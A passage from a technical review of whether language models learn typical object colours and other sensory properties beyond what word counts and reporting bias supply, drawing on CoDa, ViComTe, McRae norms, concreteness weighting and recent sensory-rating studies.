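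It is less clear that the bias makes counts less accurate for single-colour objects. The rank correlation between counts and human ratings was 0.42 for this group, 0.47 for objects with several colours and 0.44 for those with any colour. Chance could easily produce the difference between 0.42 and 0.44.

The table shows how often each system ranked the most typical colour first, as a percentage. The best-template rule gave the language models an advantage by keeping the most favourable test sentence for each object.

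| System | Single colour | Several colours | Any colour | All objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Books counts | 43.9 | 30.3 | 33.9 | 36.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 42.9 | 33.2 | 36.5 | 37.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 40.4 | 29.8 | 40.0 | 36.1 |
| ALBERT XXL | 34.3 | 26.9 | 35.7 | 31.8 |

None of the small models beat the counts on single-colour objects, and RoBERTa-large beat them by only seven of the 521 objects overall. The models' rankings were also closer to the counts than to human ratings. Averaged over two kinds of rank correlation, the models scored about 0.63 with the counts and between 0.40 and 0.43 with the human ratings. When Liu and colleagues gave RoBERTa-large the same prompt for every object, the gap was wider, at 0.56 with the counts and 0.26 with the human ratings.

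Paik and colleagues concluded that reporting bias inherently limits what a model can learn from text alone. Their results are good evidence that small models had largely learned colours as text describes them, but they tested no model with more than about 1.5 billion parameters.

### Two answers about model size

Zhang and colleagues built a dataset, ViComTe, that extends the colour test to other visible properties. They took the answers from labelled pictures, and these answers agreed better with CoDa's human ratings than Wikipedia did (a correlation of 0.64 against 0.33). They concluded that larger models do no better and that "the key to visual commonsense lies in the data".

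The evidence on size comes from a pair of BERT models and a pair of Oscar models. Oscar is a version of BERT that also learned from pictures. The table gives the percentage of first answers that were correct before the prompts were tuned.

| Property | BERT-base | BERT-large | Oscar-base | Oscar-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 11.7 | 30.3 | 24.0 | 17.1 |
| Shape | 6.7 | 28.4 | 53.0 | 38.1 |
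| Material | 30.0 | 35.7 | 43.3 | 40.5 |

BERT-large beat BERT-base on all three properties, which suggests that size helps the model trained only on text. The larger Oscar did worse than the smaller one.

Zhang and colleagues then used training data to learn better prompts for each model. This raised BERT-base's colour score to 47.4%, but BERT-large's published colour figures are the same before and after tuning. Either the tuning had no effect on BERT-large's colour results or the table repeats the old figures by mistake. On shape and material, the tuned BERT-large again scored higher than BERT-base. BERT-large has only about three times as many parameters as BERT-base, so the comparison is weak evidence about much larger models.

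Liu and colleagues tested a far wider range of model sizes, up to PaLM, a 2022 Google language model with 540 billion parameters. They used the same prompt for every object, sometimes after one or five worked examples. The table shows the five-example results as rank correlations with the human ratings and with the Google Books counts.

| System | Parameters | Right, all objects (%) | Right, single colour (%) | Correlation with people | Correlation with counts |
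|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Books counts | – | 36.3 | 43.9 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3 Ada | 350 million | 20.5 | 19.7 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 1.3 billion | 28.8 | 32.3 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 6.7 billion | 42.4 | 53.5 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 175 billion | 63.1 | 82.3 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 43.8 | 53.0 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 58.2 | 73.2 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
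| PaLM | 540 billion | 64.9 | 80.8 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

(OpenAI did not publish the sizes of the GPT-3 models behind its service, so those figures are outside estimates.)

These totals are enough to show that the largest models often gave the right answer where the counts were wrong. The counts were right for 87 of the 198 single-colour objects and wrong for 111. GPT-3 Davinci was right for 163. Even if it was right for all 87 that the counts got right, it must also have been right for at least 76 of the other 111, or 68%:

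163 − 87 = 76

The same calculation gives at least 73 for the largest PaLM. RoBERTa-large got only 85 objects right, fewer than the counts did, so all 85 could be objects that the counts also got right.

The scores may even understate PaLM's accuracy. Liu and colleagues looked at ten of its errors on single-colour objects and considered only one clearly wrong, the answer "red" for picnic baskets. In the other cases the answer key was debatable. For mangoes, PaLM answered "yellow" and the key had "orange", and for sinks, PaLM answered "white" and the key had "gray". If the same proportion held for all 38 of its errors, only about four would be real mistakes. But the researchers did not review the word-count errors in the same way, and some of those answers may also be defensible.

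### When agreement with people overtook agreement with counts

The smaller models ranked colours more like the counts than like human ratings. The largest GPT-3 model and, by a very small margin, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM were closer to the human ratings. The gap was clearer in the largest PaLM, which scored 0.66 against human ratings and 0.60 against the counts.

Liu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that very large models start to overcome reporting bias. However, the models remained close to the counts. Human ratings correlate with the counts at only 0.44, so a model that matched people perfectly would too. PaLM's correlation with the counts is much higher, at 0.60.

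A partial correlation can separate the two influences. It estimates how closely the model agrees with people once their shared agreement with the counts has been taken out:

r(model, people | counts) = (r_mp − r_mc · r_pc) / √((1 − r_mc²)(1 − r_pc²))

Here r_mp is the model's correlation with people, r_mc its correlation with the counts, and r_pc the correlation between people and the counts. Swapping people and counts in the formula gives the model's remaining agreement with the counts. The published correlations are averages over objects, so the results are rough.

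| Model | Agreement with people, allowing for counts | Agreement with counts, allowing for people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 0.55 | 0.46 |

On this estimate, larger models gained much information about colour that the counts lack, but their separate link with the counts hardly weakened. "Overcoming" reporting bias is therefore too strong a description if it means the bias disappeared.

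The reversal also depended on the five worked examples. Without them, GPT-3 Davinci's correlation was 0.53 with people and 0.65 with the counts, and the largest PaLM's was 0.44 with people and 0.66 with the counts. In both families, agreement with the counts rose steadily with model size without examples. Removing the examples also lowered accuracy, to 55.5% for GPT-3 Davinci and 42.6% for the largest PaLM. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored 34.2%, slightly below the counts' accuracy.

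Five examples cannot teach a model the colours of the other 516 objects. They probably showed it that the question was about typical colours, which let it use knowledge it already had. This suggests that a test without examples can make a model look more dependent on word counts than it needs to be.

### Could text still explain the lead?

One objection is that these models did not learn from Google Books. Wikipedia counts ranked the right colour first for only 23.3% of CoDa's objects, and their correlation with the Google Books counts was 0.67. A larger model might match the Google Books counts less closely because it fits its own training text better, which would look like growing independence from counts.

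This objection is stronger against the correlations than against the accuracy. For counts alone to explain GPT-3's 82.3% on single-colour objects, the counts in its training text would have to be right almost twice as often as those in Google Books. Liu and colleagues doubt that text collections differ that much. Researchers could check this for an open model with a searchable index of its training text, but no published study appears to have done so for colours.

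A more serious problem is that the baseline counts only colour words shortly before the object, so a large model may have learned the colour from other wording, such as "bananas turn yellow as they ripen". GPT-3 would then lead because the baseline was too weak, and it would not have had to infer anything the text leaves out. It might still have learned the fact, since people also learn facts by reading.

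Changing one word in the prompt provides some evidence on this point. The table shows how often GPT-3 Davinci, with no examples in the prompt, gave an object's most typical colour first.

| Prompt | Typical colour first (%) |
|---|---|
| most bananas have the color | 55.5 |
| all bananas have the color | 49.9 |
| bananas have the color | 46.3 |
| some bananas have the color | 27.3 |
| few bananas have the color | 22.5 |
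| no bananas have the color | 14.0 |

The lower figures at the bottom are a good sign, because "yellow" is the wrong completion of "few bananas have the color". "Green banana" occurs equally often whichever word the prompt contains, so GPT-3 cannot have relied on that count alone. But it might have learned which colours tend to follow "most" in ordinary text. Liu and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest counting over longer passages and taking words like "most" into account.

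The models also differ in more than size. Without examples, T5-XL, a Google model with 3 billion parameters, scored 44.3%, ten points above a PaLM model about 20 times as large. T5 differs from PaLM in design and training text, so comparisons within one family are more reliable. But within the GPT-3 family, the largest model was trained on text up to June 2021, and the smaller ones only up to October 2019. PaLM's rise from 43.8% to 64.9% is therefore better evidence for an effect of size.

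The models had probably not seen the answers. Paik and colleagues released CoDa in October 2021, after the training text for GPT-3 and T5 had been collected. The dates of PaLM's training text are unknown, but PaLM did not do much better than GPT-3.

### Dependence on n-grams as models train and grow

Later studies compared models with n-grams on ordinary sentences. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* reports that a model's predictions shift in a regular order during training, first towards the overall frequency of each word, then towards the frequencies of two-word sequences, then towards those of longer ones. As the predictions move towards the longer sequences, they move away from the shorter ones, and they move further away in larger models.

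This result partly answers the objection to Google Books, because the counts came from the models' own training text. It fits Liu and colleagues' finding that large models relied more on something else than on word pairs such as "green banana". That could still be another statistic of the text, since word frequency, five-word sequences and similarity of meaning together explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that models gave to words.

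Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, compared models with both n-grams and people. They used 3,085 unfinished sentences, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a ___", each with at least 100 human answers. The models were versions of Pythia, an open family of models all trained on the same text.

The rank correlation with five-word sequences from Wikipedia fell from 0.57 for the 70-million-parameter version to 0.44 for the 2.8-billion-parameter version, while agreement with the human answers generally improved with size. This is the same pattern as in the colour test, although here too the n-grams came from a substitute text.

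When about three quarters of people gave the same word, even the best model typically assigned it a probability of only about 25%. Removing repeated documents from the training text made the models agree less with the n-grams and more with people, so increasing model size is not the only way to reduce dependence on common sequences.

Being closer to n-grams can be an advantage. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) found that models resembling n-grams best predicted how long people take to read words. Whether a larger model is more like people therefore depends on what researchers measure.

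Scale does not seem to solve every problem caused by reporting bias. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) examines models trained on pictures with captions that leave out much of what people can see. It reports that more data and larger models did not improve the kinds of reasoning it tested, but warns that the trend might not hold at much larger scales. Because the tests did not concern typical colours, the result does not contradict Liu and colleagues' conclusion, but it does limit how far that conclusion extends.

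### Estimating the effect of co-occurrence

A correlation between word counts and a model's answers does not show that the counts caused the answers, since a model that had learned the facts would often give the same answers. The most direct test would be to change the counts in the training text and retrain the model, but retraining a large model is very expensive.

In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's `Factual' Predictions*, Yanai Elazar and colleagues instead estimated the effect from existing models. They asked how much more often a model gives an answer because that answer occurs most often with the subject. For each subject, they compared the answer that occurred with it most often to the second most frequent one, allowing for how often each pair occurred.

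They also used sentences that differed in meaning but called for the same type of answer. In their text, "Safari" occurs in the same sentence as "Apple" 269 times and as "Google" 256 times. The model completed "Safari is a product of ___" with "Apple" but "Safari was sold to ___" with "Boeing", so it was not simply choosing the word that appears most often with "Safari". However, it completed "Paris is not the capital of ___" with "France".

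For 25 retrained versions of BERT-base, the estimated effect averaged 17.8 percentage points, close to the roughly 19 points for the original model, and varied little. Two controls suggest that the method does not produce an effect by itself. Models with random weights and a hypothetical model that always answered correctly had effects close to zero.

The effect showed no clear trend with size across ALBERT's four versions, staying between 14.0 and 16.5 points. All four are small by the standards of the colour test, so this does not contradict the gains from GPT-3 and PaLM.

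Elazar and colleagues trained a version of RoBERTa-base on BERT's text, and it had an effect of only 5.8 points. Its answers depended more on which answer was most common with the sentence's wording, whatever the subject, an effect of 16.6 points. In a colour test, such a model would tend to give whichever colour usually follows "most of them are", for both bananas and carrots.

The averages also hide large differences between types of fact. Across the retrained BERT models, the effect of the word that most often appears with the subject was about zero for people's occupations, 2 points for birthplaces and 58 points for manufacturers. We cannot tell from these figures how large the effect would be for colours. The method also assumes that the researchers have accounted for everything that influences both the counts and the answers, an assumption they cannot test.

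Their design would transfer easily to colours. A researcher could compare "Ripe bananas are ___" with "Unripe bananas are ___". A model that only follows the colour that most often appears with "bananas" would answer "green" both times, while one that uses the whole sentence should change its answer.

Kang and Choi changed the training data, but only in a later stage of training. They removed facts whose subject and answer often occur together, so that the models had to learn from the rarer ones. The models could then recall rare facts from this training set but did no better on new rare facts, so they had not learned to resist common associations in general.

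Zhang, Li and Wu offer a possible reason in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024). They argue that models trained further on a small amount of new text tend to learn which words occur together instead of the fact that connects them.

Kang and Choi found that larger models still depended on co-occurrence, whereas Liu and colleagues found that larger models did better on colours. The different kinds of fact they tested may explain this. Half of CoDa's objects occur more than 4.6 million times in Google Books, so a large model can draw on many kinds of sentence about them, as well as on similar objects. Kang and Choi's examples include the film *La Promesse*, which occurs with France in 3,420 documents but with Belgium, the right answer, in only 87, and facts about other films do not show where it was made.

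### Typical colours in current models

No published study appears to have rerun CoDa with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest later work tests associations between colours and ideas. *Large Language Models estimate fine-grained human color-concept associations* (2024) compares GPT-4's ratings with people's for 70 concepts and 71 shades. *Advancements and limitations of LLMs in replicating human color-word associations* (2024) starts from the colour instead and tests models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o with 136 questions in Japanese. Neither study can replace a test of typical colours, because people may associate a colour with a word that doesn't name something of that colour.

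Current models would probably score well on CoDa's single-colour objects, since GPT-3 scored above 80% and many of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the answer key. A high score would be harder to interpret than it was in 2022, because the answers have been public for five years. A new test would need new objects. Ideally, it would also use an open model, so that researchers could choose objects for which counts from the model's training text favour the wrong colour.

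It would also have to separate knowledge of colours from habits in answering questions, such as always picking the first option. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) checks for this habit by offering a model two colours for each noun, in both orders. For a banana, the questions might be "The color of a banana is yellow or green?" and "The color of a banana is green or yellow?" A model that picks yellow both times has a real preference for it. The same check, with the typical colour and the most frequent colour as the two options, would show which of them the model prefers.

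## Comparing results by how concrete the property is

Property benchmarks usually average over concrete properties like "yellow" and abstract ones like "dangerous". If a language model beats word counts on concrete properties and loses on abstract ones, the differences can cancel out and the average shows a tie. The figures below are invented. A system finds a correct noun-adjective pair if it ranks the adjective among its first ten answers for the noun.

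| Properties | Correct pairs | Found by count baseline | Found by language model | Model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete, such as "yellow" | 200 | 70 (35%) | 90 (45%) | 10 points |
| Abstract, such as "dangerous" | 200 | 110 (55%) | 90 (45%) | −10 points |
| All | 400 | 180 (45%) | 180 (45%) | 0 points |

This tie depends on the mix of properties. If there were 300 concrete and 100 abstract pairs and the percentages in each row stayed the same, the model would lead 45% to 40%.

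Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern on the McRae norms, where BERT-large did better than the bigrams on properties that nearly all members of a class have and worse on the others.

Comparing results on concrete and abstract properties can help explain a tie between a model and a word-count baseline. If the model only follows word counts, its lead over the baseline should be close to zero for both kinds of property. If text omits obvious properties, a system that uses images should beat both the model and the baseline on concrete properties such as "yellow", but not on abstract ones such as "dangerous".

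Opposite leads, as in the invented table, would be evidence that the two systems use different information and tie only because of the mix.

### The most and least concrete adjective for each noun

Yang and colleagues compared concrete and abstract properties using the 411 McRae nouns that have at least two correct adjectives. For each noun, they kept only one adjective as the right answer, choosing the most concrete, the least concrete, or a random one (repeated ten times). For "spear", the most concrete adjective is "sharp" and the least concrete is "dangerous". For "pyramid", they are "triangular" and "mysterious". The score was the share of nouns for which a system ranked the chosen adjective first.

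Most of the models trained only on text did better on the least concrete adjectives. CLIP and ViLT, which were also trained on images, did better on the most concrete ones. GPT-3 was the only text model that did better on the most concrete adjectives.

GPT-3's result may partly come from its prompt. All ten adjectives in the "kiwi" example, such as "fuzzy" and "green", describe properties people can see, touch or taste, and these examples could have led GPT-3 to produce similar adjectives for other nouns.

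A higher score on either the concrete or the abstract test also limits the score on the other, because only one adjective can rank first for each noun. A system that ranks "sharp" first and "dangerous" second for "spear" succeeds on the concrete test and fails on the abstract one, although both answers are right. Yang and colleagues do not mention removing a noun's other correct adjectives from the list. Doing so would separate what a system has learned about spears from its tendency to rank one kind of word higher.

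Their discussion of this test also omits the bigram baseline, so it does not show whether the tie with word counts depends on how concrete the property is.

### Combining text and pictures

Yang and colleagues used the same idea to combine RoBERTa-large with CLIP. Each adjective has a concreteness weight c between 0 and 1, and its combined rank is:

combined rank = (1 − c) × RoBERTa's rank + c × CLIP's rank

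Suppose RoBERTa ranks "yellow" 12th for "dandelion", CLIP ranks it first, and c is 0.8. The combined rank is 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, close to CLIP's. If RoBERTa ranks "annoying" 5th, CLIP ranks it 60th, and c is 0.3, the combined rank is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 60 = 21.5. Sorting the adjectives by combined rank gives the final order.

With weights from human concreteness ratings, the first answer was correct for 40.1% of the McRae nouns, compared with 24.6% for RoBERTa and 28.5% for CLIP. Most of this gain did not depend on concreteness, since averaging the two models' ranks gave 38.7%, about seven nouns fewer, and random weights gave 35.4%. The result is therefore strong evidence that text and pictures contain different information, but weak evidence that concreteness is the best way to weight them.

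The weights mattered more on Memory Colors, where they raised the score from 71.6% with a plain average to 82.6%. But CLIP alone scored 84.4%, so the weights mainly limited how much adding RoBERTa lowered the score.

A second analysis sorted the 400 adjectives in the Cambridge norms into ten groups by concreteness. The more concrete the group, the more the combination improved on RoBERTa's ranks. This is partly a result of the formula, which gives CLIP more influence over concrete adjectives and keeps abstract ones closer to their RoBERTa ranks.

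### What the concreteness ratings measure

The weights come from the ratings in *Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas*, by Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman. The scale runs from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), but Yang and colleagues describe it as running from 0 to 5 and divide each rating by 5. The lowest possible weight is therefore 0.2, so CLIP always has at least a fifth of the influence. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 would let the weights run from 0 to 1, and the weight for "moral", rated 1.69, would fall from 0.34 to 0.17. The error does not change the order of the adjectives by concreteness, so it does not affect the test with the most and least concrete ones.

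A more serious problem is that the ratings mostly reflect sight and touch. Brysbaert and colleagues told participants to consider all the senses and gave the example of explaining "sweet" by having someone eat sugar. Even so, the ratings correlated at 0.45 with how strongly people experience a word's meaning through sight and 0.41 through touch, but only 0.19 through smell and 0.02 through taste. The correlation with hearing was negative, at −0.26. "Noisy" has a concreteness rating of 1.69 and "deafening" 1.41, although people rate both as experienced almost entirely through hearing.

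A benchmark that uses these ratings would therefore probably count "loud" for ambulances as an abstract property. Low scores on the concrete group are evidence about knowledge of what people can see and touch, not about sensory knowledge in general.

### Testing whether the lead changes

A researcher can compare systems by concreteness in four steps:

1. Find a concreteness rating for every adjective in the answer key.
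2. Divide the scale into bands, such as 1 to 2.5, 2.5 to 3.5 and 3.5 to 5, before looking at any results.
3. Score the count baseline and the language model in every band.
4. Test whether the model's lead changes from band to band.

Some adjectives have no rating, including 15 of the 209 in the McRae selection and 49 of the 400 in the Cambridge norms. Yang and colleagues gave each of these the rating of the most similarly spelled word, so "sharpened" could take the rating of "sharpen". They also trained a program to predict ratings from word vectors, and its predictions correlated at 0.76 with the human ratings. Few enough words are missing that people could rate them instead, which would be safer.

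Fixed bands also avoid a problem with choosing the most concrete adjective for each noun. If a noun's only adjectives are "expensive" and "dangerous", one of them counts as its most concrete property even though both are abstract.

Reporting the baseline in every band is essential. If a language model finds 45% of the concrete properties and 60% of the abstract ones, while word counts find 30% and 65%, the model is 15 points ahead on the concrete properties and five points behind on the abstract ones. Without the baseline, the model's scores would suggest a weakness in sensory knowledge.

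For the fourth step, the researcher should estimate the difference between the two leads and test it. A lead that is significant in one band and not in the other doesn't show that the leads differ, because the second band may just have fewer pairs.

In the invented example at the start, the leads are 10 and −10 points, a difference of 20. Suppose that the model alone finds 50 of the concrete pairs and the baseline alone finds 30, with these numbers reversed for the abstract pairs. The standard error of each lead is then:

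√(50 + 30 − 20²/200) / 200 ≈ 4.4 points

The standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or about 6.2 points, so the 95% confidence interval is about 8 to 32 points. This is strong evidence that the overall tie combines two different results.

This calculation treats all pairs as independent, but some pairs may share a noun, such as "yellow" and "annoying" for "dandelion". Repeatedly drawing random samples of nouns, each with all its pairs, and recalculating the difference each time gives a more reliable interval. A regression on each adjective's exact rating needs no bands, although it may miss a pattern that is not a steady rise or fall.

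### Other differences between the bands

Concrete and abstract adjectives also differ in ways that could change a model's lead, such as word frequency. If the concrete adjectives in a test are more common than the abstract ones, a system biased toward common words will seem to have more sensory knowledge. The researcher can compare adjectives of similar frequency, or let the lead vary with both frequency and concreteness in the regression.

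The results could also depend on how many members of a class have the property. Yang and colleagues assume that properties of nearly all members are often visible, as with red strawberries. But "healthy" is not visible, and all three people who labelled it for bananas said it applies to all of them. Comparing concrete with abstract properties only among those that nearly all members have would help to separate this effect from that of concreteness.

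If systems rank only the adjectives within a concreteness band, their scores depend partly on how many adjectives the band contains. Suppose that 60 of the 209 McRae adjectives are concrete and 149 are abstract. A random order would place 17% of the correct concrete adjectives in the first ten, but only 7% of the correct abstract ones. If systems ranked all 209 adjectives together, the figure would be 4.8% for both.

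Colours can dominate the concrete band. The adjectives in Memory Colors have an average concreteness rating of about 4.1, compared with 3.2 for the McRae selection and 3.1 for the Cambridge norms. A system that put the same ten common colours first for every noun would get nearly all the correct colours in its first ten answers. The band's score should therefore be reported with and without colours, alongside a baseline that ranks adjectives by frequency alone. If a model leads only when colours are included, it may have learned nothing special about shapes or textures.

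Finally, the ratings are for each adjective by itself. Yang and colleagues note that "useful" is probably more concrete in "useful knife" than in "useful idea". They could not test how much this matters because nearly all their nouns are concrete. *Grounded Concreteness* (2026) also notes that a word's perceived concreteness can change with its context. Ambiguous words are a related problem, since people who rate "patient" may be thinking of a person in hospital. For a benchmark of a few hundred nouns, people could rate whole phrases instead.

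### Sensory ratings by newer models

No published study appears to have repeated Yang and colleagues' concreteness test with models from 2025 or 2026. But several recent studies compare language models' ratings of how strongly people experience a word through each sense with human ratings. Most of them use the Lancaster norms, which rate about 40,000 English words on five parts of the body and six senses, including interoception (the perception of sensations inside the body).

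*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) compared ratings of about 4,400 words by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models with people's ratings. For each kind of rating, the researchers checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. The table shows how often they found no evidence of lower agreement.

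| Kind of rating | Examples | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense or movement | pleasantness, concreteness | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Senses | sight, taste | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movement | hand, foot | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

GPT-4, which was also trained on pictures, improved most over GPT-3.5 on ratings related to sight. The strength of a rating's relation to sight explained about 70% of the variation in improvement, compared with 26% for the two Google models. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a benefit of visual training, but they acknowledge that its effect is hard to isolate. They also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4, so training on pictures may not be necessary.

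Their analysis also shows why the fourth step above is useful. They sorted the words by concreteness into groups of 100 and found no overall link between concreteness and how well the models agreed with people. But the pattern varied by model and kind of rating, and agreement on sensory ratings may have been stronger for more concrete words.

In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) asked four OpenAI models to rate 3,611 words. The table shows the rank correlations between their ratings and human ratings. The last column gives the average correlation between two random groups of ten people.

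| Sense | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Touch | −0.10 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Hearing | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Taste | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Smell | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Interoception | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

For sight, taste and smell, GPT-4's ratings agreed with people's about as well as two small groups of people agreed with each other. GPT-4o can process sound and video in addition to pictures, but it did much worse than GPT-4 on sight, so handling more kinds of input did not guarantee more human-like ratings.

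Lee and colleagues also checked whether similarity in text could explain the ratings, using an OpenAI system that turns words into vectors. The distance between two words' vectors correlated only weakly with the difference in their ratings, at 0.14 for people and 0.14 to 0.17 for the models. Simple similarity between words therefore explains little of the models' agreement with people, although this check did not test word counts.

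Smaller models can make striking mistakes. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (Conde, González and colleagues, 2025) reports that people rated "lemon" 4.45 out of 5 for taste. GPT-4o rated it 4.49, but Gemma-2-9B rated it 0.01. A model trained on so much text has probably learned some connection between lemons and taste, so the low rating may reflect difficulty with the question or the scale.

Results from further training support this suspicion. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini on human ratings. Before training, the eleven correlations between its ratings and people's ranged from −0.08 for sight to 0.51 for hand movements. Afterwards, seven were above 0.8, and the lowest was 0.56, for taste. Training on Dutch ratings also improved the model's English ratings, while training on questions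 and answers helped very little.

GPT-4o-mini may already have had much of this knowledge and learned only how to express it as a rating. But it could also have copied ratings from similar training words, as a classifier can label peaches by their similarity to apples. The low starting point is uncertain too, since Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.33 for sight with the same model. The two studies used different words and methods, so a single low correlation is weak evidence that a model lacks sensory knowledge.

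The most recent figures come from *The Grounding Gap*, which tested 21 models on human ratings of 751 nouns. The table shows correlations for seven of the models. The first column of results averages five sensory ratings, such as colour and taste, and the second covers a person's own movement.

| Model | Senses | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
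| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.16 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.30 | 0.56 |

The strongest models' sensory ratings now closely match people's, so the older finding that language models do poorly on these ratings no longer holds in general. Movement remains a weakness, and larger models are not reliably better at it. The Llama and Qwen3 8B models take only text, so text can supply much of what these ratings require. Qwen3-VL 8B also accepts pictures, but it scored far below the text-only Qwen3 model of the same size. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) cites a similar 2025 finding by Bavaresco and Fernández that text-only models can capture experience-based meaning better than models that also use pictures.

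These ratings are less specific than what a property benchmark measures. A model can correctly rate "lemon" as strongly connected with taste without ranking "sour" above "salty". None of these studies reports how well word counts would predict the same ratings.

Another experiment in *The Grounding Gap* is closer to a property benchmark. Models list five properties for each noun, and another model sorts these into four broad types, such as parts of the thing and situations in which it occurs. The score is the correlation between each model's mix of types and people's across nouns. All 21 models scored higher for concrete nouns (0.36 to 0.53) than for abstract ones (0.18 to 0.37), while the estimated human level was about 0.92 for both. But the experiment divides nouns by concreteness, not properties, and it doesn't check whether the listed properties are true, so a model could get the same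 credit for listing "blue skin" for a lemon as for listing "yellow skin".
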